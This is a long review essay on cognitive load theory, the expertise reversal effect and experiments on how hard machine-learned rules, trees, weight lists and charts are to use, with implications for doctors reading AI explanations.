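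A worked example can still waste effort if readers have to search because of its layout. Cooper (1990), in *Cognitive load theory as an aid for instructional design*, describes an experiment by Paul Chandler and Sweller on trainees learning to test electrical insulation. One version of the instructions kept the text apart from the diagram. It told trainees to leave the main switch on and the fuses in, remove the main earth from the neutral bar, and connect one lead of the meter to the earth wire and the other to the active wire. Trainees had to find each part on the diagram while remembering the rest of the instruction. The other version gave the same information with the text built into the diagram.

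The trainees with the integrated version did better on written theory tests and on practical tests, both straight after the training and three months later. Researchers call the disadvantage of the separate version the split-attention effect. This result is the clearest evidence for the advice to remove extraneous load, because the two versions differed only in where the reader had to look.

Cooper went further and advised designers to delete all "nice-to-know" information, and to drop either the text or the diagram if both conveyed the same thing. But whether text adds anything to a diagram depends on the reader, and the trainees in this experiment were all learning the basics.

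### When guidance stops helping

The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga, working with Chandler and Sweller, studied what happens to these benefits as people learn. They trained beginners intensively in a narrow area over several weeks and compared forms of instruction at several points. Everyone received the same training between tests, so better lessons for one group could not explain a change in which form worked better.

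Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1998), in *Levels of Expertise and Instructional Design*, used electrical wiring diagrams. At first, trainees learned best when explanations of the circuit appeared inside the diagram. This advantage shrank after some training, and after more training, the trainees who saw the diagram without text rated the material as easier and scored higher on the tests. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (2000) found the same pattern when a recorded voice explained the diagrams. Beginners benefited from the narration, but after an additional training session the group with the diagram alone did better.

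*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) collects the results of this series as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers in the table mean that the group given more guidance scored higher.

| Subject | More guidance | Less guidance | Early in training | Later in training |
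|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams, fault-finding test | Text inside the diagram | Diagram alone | +1.89 | −0.88 |
| Wiring diagrams, operation and troubleshooting test | Text inside the diagram | Diagram alone | +1.67 | −0.44 |
| Mechanical engineering diagrams | Narrated explanation | Diagram alone | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Programs for relay circuits | Worked examples | Problem solving | +0.90 | +0.23 |
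| Switching equations | Worked examples | Problem solving | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Switching equations | Worked examples | Exploring with an on-screen template | +0.69 | −0.33 |

Guidance became less effective as learners advanced in all six comparisons, but the degree of harm varied. The worked examples for relay programs stopped helping much but did not become harmful. In the fifth comparison, the trainees already knew something about the subject and did not benefit from worked examples even at the start.

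Kalyuga calls this pattern the expertise reversal effect and explains it by what directs a person's attention during a task. An expert's schemas indicate what to look at and what to do next. A beginner has no such schemas and falls back on trial and error unless instruction provides that guidance. Instruction becomes a problem when the learner already has schemas that provide the same guidance. If a trainee can read a circuit from the diagram but also has to read a sentence about it, she must work out whether the sentence matches what she already knows. That takes working memory and teaches her nothing, so the same explanation that was essential in the first week has become extraneous load.

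The reader can avoid this cost only by ignoring the explanation. In a study by Yeung and colleagues (1998), which Kalyuga also reviews, some readers had definitions printed directly above difficult words, and others had a glossary at the end of the text. Fifth-grade students understood the text better with the definitions above the words, while university students understood it better with the glossary. A glossary is a classic split-attention layout, but readers who already know the words don't need to use it.

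Danielle McNamara and her colleagues (1996) found a similar reversal but explained it differently. They added explanations to a science text so that readers would have fewer gaps to fill. Readers who knew little about the subject benefited, but knowledgeable readers did better on inference questions after reading the original text. McNamara and her colleagues thought the gaps had made knowledgeable readers think harder, whereas Kalyuga's explanation is that the fuller text demanded too much of them.

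Effort ratings can help separate the two accounts. If the shorter version works because it makes experts think harder, they should report more effort with it. In the wiring-diagram and glossary studies, the more advanced participants reported less effort. That favours Kalyuga's explanation for those experiments, although it doesn't rule out McNamara's for her own. Motivation may also contribute. In another study Kalyuga describes in a later article, university students kept a learning journal with the help of written prompts. Once they were used to journal writing, those who still received prompts were less motivated and put in less effort than those without them.

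Advanced learners can evidently need guidance again when the content becomes hard enough, which limits how far the expertise reversal effect extends. Lee and colleagues (2006) taught middle-school students about gases with a simulation that showed temperature, pressure and volume as words and numbers, either alone or with added pictures such as burners and weights. When students had to consider two of the quantities at once, the pictures helped those with little knowledge of science and hindered those with more. When they had to consider all three, the pictures helped both groups. Cognitive load theory predicts this, because element interactivity depends on the material as well as the reader.

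### Professionals reading *Othello*

The trainees in these studies became competent at a few types of task within weeks. Oksa and colleagues (2010) instead gave the same explanatory notes on Shakespeare to schoolchildren and to professionals who had spent their careers working with the plays. *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* (Kalyuga, 2018) presents the study to teachers as an example of a full reversal.

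The text was the 22-line speech in which Othello decides to kill his wife Desdemona. The notes put a line of modern English under each original line, turned metaphors into literal sentences and gave one interpretation where scholarly editions offer several. Oksa and colleagues made the notes hard to distinguish from the verse so that beginners would read both.

The beginners were twenty Year 10 students at a Sydney school, none of whom knew the play. Half of them read the speech with the notes and half without. They had seven minutes to read it at least twice, rated its difficulty from 1 to 9 and then answered ten questions. Some questions were about details, such as how Othello describes Desdemona's skin. Others were about the whole speech, such as what signs it gives of his love for her.

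The professionals were 22 actors, directors, teachers and academics in Australia and Britain who had recently worked with *Othello*. On a preliminary test, they answered an average of 7.4 questions out of 8 correctly, compared with 2.2 for the students. The professionals followed the same procedure, but individually, in their offices or dressing rooms. In a third experiment, 20 other Year 10 students read a speech from *Romeo and Juliet*. The table shows how much the notes raised or lowered each group's average, calculated from the published test statistics.

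| Measure | Students, *Othello* | Professionals, *Othello* | Students, *Romeo and Juliet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating (1 to 9) | −1.7 | +4.8 | −2.6 |
| Score on questions of detail | +2.3 out of 10 | −2.4 out of 10 | +1.9 out of 13 |
| Score on questions about the whole speech | +2.0 out of 12 | −4.6 out of 12 | +1.8 out of 16 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The notes made the speech easier for both groups of students but nearly five points harder for people who knew it well.

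Oksa and colleagues asked the professionals what they had thought about while reading. All 11 who had read the plain verse described analysing it, for instance by decoding its imagery, and six recalled performances or related texts. Of the 11 who had read the notes, seven said they had compared them with their own understanding, and seven said the notes had broken their concentration. One reported asking after each line, "is that the interpretation that I would offer?" Two disagreed with the notes, two found a single reading too narrow for Shakespeare, and only one thought the notes had added something.

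These accounts closely fit the proposed mechanism and explain it better than a rating of 7 or 8 could. But participants gave them from memory after the test, and several professionals called the notes frustrating. Someone irritated by a crude paraphrase may concentrate less on the questions that follow, regardless of the load on their working memory.

The notes also suited this audience poorly, since Oksa and colleagues had written them for schoolchildren and chosen a layout that nobody could skip. The experiment therefore shows that compulsory notes for beginners hinder professionals. The one participant who valued the notes said that they had revealed a step in Othello's reasoning. Notes that professionals had written for each other, on a point that scholars dispute, might have done better, but the experiment did not include any.

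### How large the reversal is and when it appears

Professional actors know *Othello* better than fifteen-year-olds do, but they are also older, have larger vocabularies and care about the text. Any of these differences might explain why they reacted badly to the notes. Rey and Fischer (2013), in *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, avoided this problem by creating the difference in expertise themselves. They randomly assigned 93 students to read one of two introductions to statistical data analysis. The introduction for the "experts" had additional examples and illustrations. Within each group, some students then used a computer program with explanations, and the others used it without them.

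The reversal appeared on the transfer test, which required students to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not on the retention test, which measured what they remembered. Because the experiment assigned students to the expert group at random, knowledge alone could account for the result on the transfer test. But the experts had only read a better introduction, so Rey and Fischer's experiment supports the mechanism but provides very little evidence about people with years of experience.

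Whether redundant detail appears to harm specialists may depend on what a study measures. A designer might find no harm when testing whether specialists can recall an explanation, but find it when they have to use the explanation on a new case.

In 2025 Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers from Learning and the Brain, students with little prior knowledge learned more with strong support than with weak support (effect size 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with weak support (effect size −0.428).

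If scores follow a bell curve, the average beginner with strong support did better than about 69 percent of beginners with weak support, and the average advanced learner with weak support did better than about 67 percent of advanced learners with strong support. The two effects are similar in size, though the beginners' gain from strong support was nearly a fifth larger than the advanced learners' loss.

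A study that mixes beginners and more advanced learners can miss an effect when the explanation helps one group about as much as it harms the other. If the effect were 0.505 for half the participants and −0.428 for the other half, the average would be about 0.04. The researchers would probably conclude that the explanation made no difference, although its effect on each group was moderate. Studies of AI explanations that recruit junior and senior staff together run the same risk unless they measure what each participant knows.

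Tetzlaff and colleagues found that the reversal grew with students' age and was strongest in higher education, although they had few studies from primary schools. It was weaker in languages and the humanities. The Shakespeare study does not fit well with this last finding, because the professionals' loss on questions about the whole speech equalled an effect size of about −2.9, nearly seven times the average loss for advanced learners. Part of the gap may exist because the professionals knew far more than the advanced students in a typical study. Another part may be due to chance, because an average based on 11 people per group is unreliable.

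The early trainee studies also reported effects well above the later average. The initial benefits in the wiring-diagram study, 1.67 and 1.89, were more than three times the average benefit for beginners. Small experiments reach statistical significance only when the difference happens to be large, so if researchers or journals leave the other results unpublished, the published effects will be too large. The average across 60 studies is more reliable than any one of the early experiments, but it would still be too high if many studies that found no reversal were never published.

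### From advanced students to practising specialists

Kalyuga uses "expertise" to mean the ability to perform fluently on one class of tasks, and notes that even preschool children can be experts at certain paper-folding tasks. The 2018 article distinguishes this from professional expertise and describes the research participants as ranging from young schoolchildren to undergraduates. Most of the evidence therefore compares students who know a little with students who know more. The main exception is the Shakespeare study, which tested 22 professionals on a single speech.

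The same text can help one reader and hinder another, so testing an explanation on students does not show how well it suits cardiologists. If the mechanism is right, the reversal should be stronger in specialists than in advanced students, because specialists have more schemas for an explanation to duplicate. The Shakespeare professionals did not skip familiar material, which counts against the assumption that a fuller explanation can do no harm because experts will skip what they already know.

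Whether an explanation helps or hinders depends on whether it is redundant for its reader, and AI explanations usually include something the reader doesn't know. Suppose a doctor reads in an AI explanation that high lactate and low blood pressure are signs of shock. The doctor learned this in medical school, and reading it again is a nuisance. The next sentence explains that the model lowered its risk estimate because the white cell count was normal, which the doctor could not have known. Judging by the teaching experiments, the first kind of sentence should get in the way and the second should help, because even a specialist may be new to the model.

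The guidance in teaching experiments is correct. An actor who checks a note against their own reading of *Othello* therefore gains nothing that the play wouldn't have given them, and Oksa and colleagues could reasonably classify the effort as extraneous. But an AI system's reasons may be wrong, so a doctor who compares them with their own view of the patient is doing what the hospital wants, and the same load is not wasted.

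The experiments also measured learning or comprehension, whereas a doctor has to make a decision. A complete reversal changes which form of instruction works better, but Kalyuga points out that experts usually still outperform beginners under every form. An experienced doctor who loses a few seconds to a redundant explanation may still treat the patient correctly, and the test scores of trainees or actors don't show how often the delay or distraction would change the treatment.

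Kalyuga recommends that teachers measure what learners know and withdraw guidance as they improve. In the journal-writing study, students whose prompts were removed step by step, according to their own progress, did better than students who kept all of them. Software on a ward could adapt in the same way, showing a new user the full explanation and later only what is unusual about the case. It could also keep the explanation closed until the doctor asks for it, like the glossary at the end of the text. Oksa and colleagues suggested optional notes for readers of Shakespeare, but warned that this relies on people judging their own understanding accurately, because a reader can follow the literal meaning of a line without noticing the metaphor. Similarly, a doctor who has misread the model without realising it has no reason to open the explanation.

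## Formal models of how hard a rule is to use

A program may generate thousands of explanations, too many to test each one on readers, so its designers need a way to estimate in advance how hard an explanation is to use. Machine learning researchers began looking for such a method in the 1980s, when computers learned chess rules that chess experts could not follow.

### Rules for chess endgames

The early programs learned decision trees. Researchers described chess endgame positions by carefully chosen features of the board, and a program called ID3 built a tree that classified each position by how far it was from a forced win. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) report in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees because of their complexity.

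The computer scientist Donald Michie argued that a learning program should also be able to teach. His strictest standard, ultra-strong machine learning, requires that people who study what the program has learned do better than people who study only examples. He also described a "human window", which Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, explain as a balance between storage and computation. Knowledge that people can use has to be small enough to memorise and simple enough to apply in their heads. A table listing the best move for every chess position would take no thought to use but is too large to memorise, while a short procedure that tries every continuation to the end of the game is easy to memorise but takes too much computation to carry out mentally.

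In 1995 Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton published a program that learned the best play near the end of a game and expressed it as logical rules. They limited each definition to seven plus or minus two clauses, or if-then statements, based on Miller's estimate of how many chunks people can hold in immediate memory.

The seven-clause cap was a sensible working limit, but the reasoning behind it was loose. Miller's subjects had to remember all their items at once, whereas a chess player can read a definition clause by clause and stop at the first one that fits the position. Clauses may also differ in size, with one containing a single condition and another five. And a definition of seven clauses can refer to other definitions of seven clauses each, so the cap does not limit how much a player has to understand in total.

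### Counting rules and conditions

Designers still mostly rely on counts of this kind. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas that researchers use to describe explanations. They deliberately define complexity as the cognitive effort an explanation demands rather than its size, but acknowledge that the formulas in use measure size in various ways.

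Five counts are common for sets of rules, and each leaves out something that affects a reader.

| Count | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | How much there is to read in the whole model | A given patient may need only one of them |
| Length of the longest rule | The most conditions that any single rule contains | Few patients may ever reach that rule |
| Total number of conditions | Overall length | One rule with twelve conditions and six rules with two get the same count |
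| Repeated terms | How often the same measurement comes up again | Repetition saves looking up a value but may add a second cut-off to remember |
| Distinct concepts | How many different things the reader has to know about | The reader may know them already |

A change that lowers some counts can also raise others. Suppose a model rates patients as high-risk if their lactate is above 4, their systolic pressure is below 100 and at least one of three further conditions holds: age above 65, breathing rate above 24 or heart rate above 110. Written as three rules, each starting with lactate and pressure, the model has nine conditions, a longest rule of three conditions and five distinct concepts. A designer could instead define "shock" as high lactate with low pressure and use that word in the three rules. This reduces the total to eight conditions and the longest rule to two, but increases the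 number of statements from three to four and the number of concepts from five to six.

A doctor already has a schema for shock, so the sixth concept adds no load and the second version is easier. A newcomer has to learn the definition and keep it in mind while reading the rules. No weighting of the five counts can be right for both readers, because none of the counts depends on who is reading. Experiments with non-specialists have since varied several of these counts separately and show which ones matter, at least for people without such schemas.

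### Visual chunks and accuracy

Charts have no clauses to count, so in *COGAM* (2020) Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues proposed counting visual chunks, the pieces into which a reader's eye divides a chart. They worked with models that predict a number, such as the price of a house, by adding up one contribution from each feature. In the simplest kind, each contribution is a weight multiplied by the feature's value, and the chart has one bar per feature. A generalised additive model (GAM) has a curve for each feature instead, which usually makes it more accurate but gives the reader a whole page of line graphs.

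Earlier research on graphs had found that people take longer to read a line that changes direction. Abdul and colleagues therefore cut each curve at its peaks and troughs, so that a line that rises, falls and rises again counts as three chunks. Straight lines and bars have weights of their own, α and β:

load = sections of curve + α × straight lines + β × bars

To set the weights, they gave each of 305 people one of 27 charts about house prices, told them they would have to answer questions from memory, and timed how long they studied the chart. On the logarithmic scale they used for reading time, each straight line added 0.071, each bar 0.048 and each section of curve 0.039. They reported α as 1.83 and β as 0.686. This β appears to be the weight of a bar relative to a straight line. The formula's unit is a section of curve, and relative to that the fitted numbers give a bar a weight of about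 1.2. The difference matters to a designer because a bar adds more reading time than a section of curve if its weight is 1.2, but less if it is 0.686. A complete curve had between three and four sections on average, so it added nearly as much as three bars by the fitted numbers, or as much as five if 0.686 is the weight of a bar relative to a section.

Even with people's age and recall included, the equation accounted for only about a third of the variation in reading time. It can rank types of chart, but it can't predict how long a particular person will need to read one.

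The program COGAM uses the formula to search for compromises between accuracy and load. It straightens some of the curves, smooths others and drops the least informative features, recording the accuracy and estimated load of every version. Across four datasets, accuracy generally rose with load. On two of them, some charts with a few curves and some bars were about as accurate as the full set of curves, at roughly the load of the bars alone. A designer can then choose the version that suits the user. Abdul and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a song may prefer a simple, less accurate explanation, while a doctor may need a more accurate one and accept the higher load.

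They tested one mixed chart with 398 people, comparing it with bars alone and with the full set of curves. People studied the mixed chart as quickly as the bars and remembered it as well, and they were slower with the curves and remembered them less well. But when people could see the chart again and had to work out how much the price would change if a feature moved from one value to another, their errors were largest with the bars, smaller with the mixed chart and smallest with the curves. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math." A curve shows both prices, while a bar gives a number the reader has to multiply by, much as the doctor in the hospital example had to do the adding up with the invented score.

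The display that was quickest to study was the hardest to apply, and a formula fitted to study time could not have shown this. Neither could people's own ratings, since they rated the effort about equally high for all three charts, at 5.8 out of 7 on average. The participants were also a select group, as only about a fifth of the 1,858 people who began the study passed the initial chart-reading test.

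### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues returned to rules and to Michie's standard. They wanted to predict when a machine-learned rule would help people and when it would make them worse at a task. They measure the explanatory effect as a difference between two groups:

explanatory effect = accuracy with examples and explanation − accuracy with examples alone

If people who studied the explanation get 70 percent of new questions right and people who saw only the examples get 60 percent, the effect is +10 points and the explanation is beneficial. If the first group gets 50 percent, the effect is −10 points and the explanation is harmful. This measure allows for the possibility, ignored in most studies of explanations, that people might have been better off without one.

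They then conjecture that a rule helps only if it stays within two limits, one for learning the rule and one for applying it, which together form the cognitive window.

For learning, they assume that a person searches through possible rules, and that the search fails when there are too many. They calculate the number of possibilities that a group of people can handle, B, from four quantities:

B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

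Here m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p is the number of concepts available, j is the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can understand. To build a clause, the learner picks a template and fills 1 + j places, one for whatever the clause defines and j for its conditions. Each place can take any of the p concepts, so there are m × p^(1 + j) possible clauses. In their game experiments m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32. Each further clause multiplies the total by 32, so a limit of n = 4 gives 32⁴, or 1,048,576, possible sets of rules, while n = 2 gives only 1,024. A rule of seven clauses belongs to a space of about 34 billion. They expect an explanation to do harm if the space for its rule is larger than B.

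These numbers add little information beyond n. The size of the space for a particular rule and the bound B both depend on the same m, p and j, so the space exceeds the bound exactly when the rule has more than n clauses. In practice, the bound is a cap on the number of clauses, like Bain and Muggleton's, but it improves on theirs because researchers set it by observing a particular group of readers. Search also describes working out a rule from examples better than it describes reading a finished rule.

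Under the second limit, an explanation can help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem with minimal knowledge, such as how to move and what counts as a win. Work here means the number of symbols a person goes through on the way to an answer. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares. The table gives an example of a single move on a board where X can complete a line.

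| Step | Symbols | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask where a move could lead | "move" (1), the current position (10), the unknown result (1) | 12 |
| Find a possible answer | "move" (1), the current position (10), the new position (10) | 21 |
| Register that an answer exists | success (1) | 1 |
| Total | | 34 |

This has two weaknesses as a measure of working memory load. It adds up everything a person processes from start to finish, whereas cognitive load theory concerns how much they must hold at any one moment. It also counts nine squares separately, although anyone who has played the game sees two crosses and a gap as one thing. Miller had dropped a measure based on the amount of information for a similar reason. These weaknesses affect the comparison between two methods less than the totals, because both methods involve the same board.

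### Testing the window with a game

For their test, Ai and colleagues had a program learn how to win at noughts and crosses from positions one, two or three moves away from victory. They gave it the concept of a pair, meaning two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. The resulting rules differed greatly in what they asked of a player:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, play so that you have exactly two pairs and your opponent has none.
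- To win in three, play so that you have exactly one pair, and so that after your opponent blocks it you can reach a position that wins in two.

The two-move rule is short and offers a shortcut, since a player who checks for pairs doesn't have to imagine each of the opponent's replies. The one-move rule offers no shortcut, because looking for a completed line is already the simplest method. The three-move rule also offers a shortcut, but it has seven clauses when written out in full.

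Ai and colleagues used noughts and crosses itself in their first three trials, with undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. No group showed a consistent effect. The researchers thought that the adults already knew the game too well to improve and that the explanations had overwhelmed the pupils.

They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. Each territory is marked with one or more resources, and a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three that share a resource. Every line in noughts and crosses corresponds to an island or a resource, so the strategy is identical, but few people notice that the games are the same.

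Participants chose moves in 15 positions, five for each distance from victory, then trained on nine positions and faced 15 more. During training everyone saw which of two moves was correct, and one group also saw text and pictures, based on the learned rules, that explained why. Of 90 people recruited online, 58 had starting scores close enough to the average to enter the main comparison, 29 in each group.

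The results fitted the window. Explanations made no difference on one-move positions. On two-move positions, people who had seen explanations did better than people who had not (p = 0.028). On three-move positions, the two groups had similar scores before training, but the scores of the group with explanations fell afterwards (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues attribute the fall to partial learning. A player who remembers only "make exactly one pair" from the three-move rule will confidently make pairs that don't lead to a win, whereas a player without the rule might have thought the position through. A doctor who remembers only two of a rule's five conditions could make the same kind of mistake.

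This is the clearest demonstration among the formal models that a correct explanation can make people worse at a task, but it is a small one. The experiment tested three kinds of position, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would leave the harm significant but not the benefit. The three-move positions were also the hardest, so rule length and problem difficulty increased together. Teaching the same positions with a shorter and a longer rule could have separated the two effects.

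The limit on clauses, n, also came from the experiment whose results it is used to explain. Ai and colleagues asked some of the participants to describe their strategies in writing. The online participants seldom described more than two clauses of the three-move rule, and a group of German university students seldom described more than four. Ai and colleagues used these numbers as the values of n, so a rule of seven clauses exceeded both limits. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure n in one group and use it to predict which rules harm another. The bound of about a million applies to the students, only nine of whom entered the comparison, seven with explanations and two without. They showed no significant harm. The online group did show significant harm, but its bound was only 1,024.

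### Teaching order and explanations by language models

A rule that is too long to learn at once may be learnable in parts. Ai and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the merge sort algorithm, which orders a list by repeatedly merging short ordered lists into longer ones. By their count, defining sorting takes five clauses for someone without the concept of merging but only three for someone who already has it, so the learned concept functions as a schema.

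Participants arranged pieces of fruit from light to heavy by comparing their weights on a balance, without seeing any numbers. Some learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort a jumbled one, and others learned in the opposite order. Within each order, half saw explanations of merging derived from machine-learned rules. The analysis covered 79 of the 124 people recruited, in four groups of about 20.

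Those who learned merging first were better at sorting afterwards (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on either task, in either order. Ai and colleagues had predicted this for merging, because the rule offered no shortcut over the minimal method, but they had hoped that the explanations would help with sorting. They matched each person's sequence of weighings to known algorithms. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts resembling merge sort rose from 2.5 percent in training to 10 percent in the test. With explanations, it rose only from zero to 2.5 percent, and the largest increase was in a different method, quick sort. The groups are too small for these shares to be strong evidence, but they don't suggest that explaining merging led people to use it when sorting. The benefit of learning merging first suggests that hospitals should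 introduce the concepts in a model's rules, such as its definition of shock, before the rules themselves.

In all these experiments, researchers wrote templates to turn logical rules into readable text, which is slow work for every new subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the text instead. Their participants had to find the most informative test for locating a fault in an electrical circuit, which is generally the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. They then solved the same kind of problem for blocked water pipes and for searching an ordered list. One group learned from examples with feedback, a second also received explanations written by language models, and a third received short explanations written by experts.

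The planned analysis of 144 people found no significant difference among the groups in any of the three subjects. The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this subgroup, people given the short expert explanations did clearly better on circuits than people given only examples, by about one standard deviation. They also did better than people given the language models' explanations, by nearly as much. The models' explanations were no better than examples alone.

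Ai and colleagues think the experts' texts worked because they were brief and kept to the central rule. That agrees with the cognitive window, but the texts also differed in authorship and wording, and a split based on one question is a crude measure of ability. The result on quality ratings is firmer. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations for the study, rated the machine-written explanations above the older hand-made templates, partly because the machine-written ones were fuller. The ratings therefore favored the detail that may have made the texts harder to use. The machine-written explanations came from models available in early 2025, and newer models may write better ones, especially if asked for a short rule instead of a thorough explanation.

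### Simulating readers of rules and weights

None of these formulas describes what a reader does with an explanation. To find out, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, began by asking 24 students to think aloud while predicting an AI system's output, sometimes with an explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. The explanation was either a decision tree or a list of six weights, one for each attribute. The students also had to change one attribute so that the AI's answer would flip.

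Some students using weights multiplied the largest values by their weights and roughly added up the results. Others skipped the arithmetic and relied on a general sense of which attributes raised or lowered the total. One reasoned that a wine's alcohol was high and its vinegar taint and pH were low, so the total had to be positive. Students using a tree followed the branches from the top, comparing one value at a time with a cut-off. When they worked from memory, they had to recall every attribute and cut-off along the way, and one student compared a value with 0.56 instead of 0.72.

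To flip the answer, students with weights estimated how far the total had to move and adjusted one attribute by that much. Students with a tree moved a value across the cut-off at the top or at the end of the branch. Students with either format sometimes repeated an earlier change, which was quick but often wrong.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a simulated reader called CoXAM. Its memory stores small records, which become easier to retrieve the more often and the more recently the reader has used them. The researchers also call these records chunks, but they are items in long-term memory. A weight takes one record. A tree takes one for the attribute at each branching point, one for each cut-off, one for each branch and one for each final answer. A full tree with three levels of questions therefore takes 36 records, while a list of six weights takes six. Recalling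 a single path through the tree takes about ten, but if one retrieval fails, the reader can't finish the path.

The simulated reader chooses the strategy with the highest value:

value = probability of matching the AI − γ × expected time

The quantity γ is the penalty a person assigns to each second of thinking. In the model, reading an item takes one second and each calculation takes two. Deciding takes additional time, which grows when the evidence is mixed. For example, the decision is quick when the contributions are +3 and +1, which point the same way, and slower when they are +3 and −2, which nearly cancel out.

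Suppose using weights gives a 73 percent chance of being right in 11.1 seconds, and following the tree gives 71 percent in 9.1 seconds. (The times come from CoXAM for one of the tasks, but the percentages are invented.) If the time penalty γ is 0.02 per second, the weights score 0.73 − 0.222 = 0.508 and the tree scores 0.71 − 0.182 = 0.528, so the reader uses the tree. If γ is 0.004, the scores are 0.686 and 0.674, and the reader uses the weights. The same person might therefore prefer the tree during a busy shift and the weights during a quiet one. Cognitive load theory explains why a hard explanation overwhelms people, but CoXAM also explains why people choose a less accurate method when they could easily have used a better one.

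Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested the model in a study with 340 people and 27,600 trials. Participants predicted whether an AI would rate a wine as high or low in quality, or which of two types it would assign to a mushroom, and then tried to flip its answers. They worked from explanations that used rules, weights or a mixture of the two, and that agreed with the AI in 90 percent of cases.

People predicted the AI's answers more accurately when they could see the decision tree than when they had to remember it. Their accuracy was 78.7 percent for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine with the tree in view, and 63.9 percent for both from memory. When the explanation used weights instead of a tree, removing it made no significant difference to accuracy.

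Neither weights nor rules were better throughout. For wine, people working from memory did better with weights than with rules (72.3 against 63.9 percent). They also flipped the AI's answer in 43.6 percent of attempts with weights, against 26.8 percent with rules. For mushrooms, people with the explanation in view did better with rules (78.7 against 65.6 percent). Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is because the mushroom data contain more relationships that are not simple sums, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. This agrees with the earlier point about which models each format can describe faithfully.

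They also varied the size of the explanations, using trees with two or three levels and lists of three or six weights. Size had no significant effect on performance. This is some evidence against choosing an explanation by counting its parts, although even six weights may be few enough for most people to handle.

CoXAM reproduced these results closely. Its accuracy in predicting the AI's answers differed from people's by 1.8 percentage points on average across 12 combinations of task and explanation. For flipping the answers, the gap was 5.5 points. But the model had first been fitted to each participant's own answers, so the match shows that it can describe people's behaviour and doesn't show how well it would predict a new person's. For mushroom rules, a plain decision tree with some random error described people's answers about as well with fewer adjustable numbers.

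The difference between reading an explanation and recalling it matters more for what a doctor learns about the system over months than for using an explanation already on the screen, since a doctor who never memorises the rules will not notice when a new warning departs from them. But the participants were members of the public who had never worked with these data, and the simulated reader also starts without training in the subject, so a specialist might find a tree built from familiar cut-offs much easier to recall than this study suggests. Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave specialised fields such as healthcare to future work, and recommend basing any simulated reader on the strategies of the people it represents.

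## Controlled experiments on rules with non-specialists

When Bin Rawshan and colleagues tested CoXAM, their participants did about as well with larger trees and longer lists of weights as with smaller trees and shorter lists. Other researchers have found that the size of a rule does have an effect, mostly on how long people take to use it.

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies to test the common claim that smaller models are easier to use. Participants saw credit-scoring models of several sizes, presented as lists of rules, decision trees or decision tables, which show combinations of conditions in a grid. With larger models, people took longer, made more mistakes and felt less confident. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that a model loses its practical value beyond some threshold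 of complexity, although the link with size was weaker in parts of the study. People were most accurate with the tables and liked them best. But Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, point out that the study does not report whether participants knew anything about credit. They may have found large models hard only because the subject was new to them.

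### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ruled out prior knowledge by giving participants rules about aliens. A computer had supposedly learned these rules, which described either the food the aliens liked or the medicines they needed. For example, an alien who was calm, or who was grumpy on a rainy day, wanted dairy or vegetables. Each question concerned a different alien, and the rules stayed on the screen beside a dictionary that listed, say, bagels and rice as grains.

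People answered three kinds of question. In forward simulation, they chose something that would suit the alien. In verification, they checked a recommendation. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments, and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any answer.

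The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer, on average.

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 2 to 10 lines | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2 or 5 items | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | Named or not | +13.0 | +7.9 |
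| Each condition appearing once more | 2 to 5 times | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Going from one new concept to five therefore cost people about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten cost eight or nine. Both effects of new concepts were statistically significant for medicines and for recipes, and the effect of repetition was significant for neither. The effects of length held up in only one of the two settings after a correction for the number of tests. (The published figures point to the medicines, although the accompanying text names the recipes.)

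Lage and colleagues had expected it to help if a line at the top defined a name for a combination of conditions, so that later lines could use the name instead of repeating the combination. People were slower with the names, perhaps because the extra definitions made the rules harder to scan. Lage and colleagues call these definitions "cognitive chunks", but a chunk in Miller's sense is a unit the person already knows well, as a doctor knows "shock", and not a definition they have just read for the first time. The result therefore supports avoiding invented concepts in a rule, but it doesn't show that specialists would be better off if a rule spelled out the concepts they already use.

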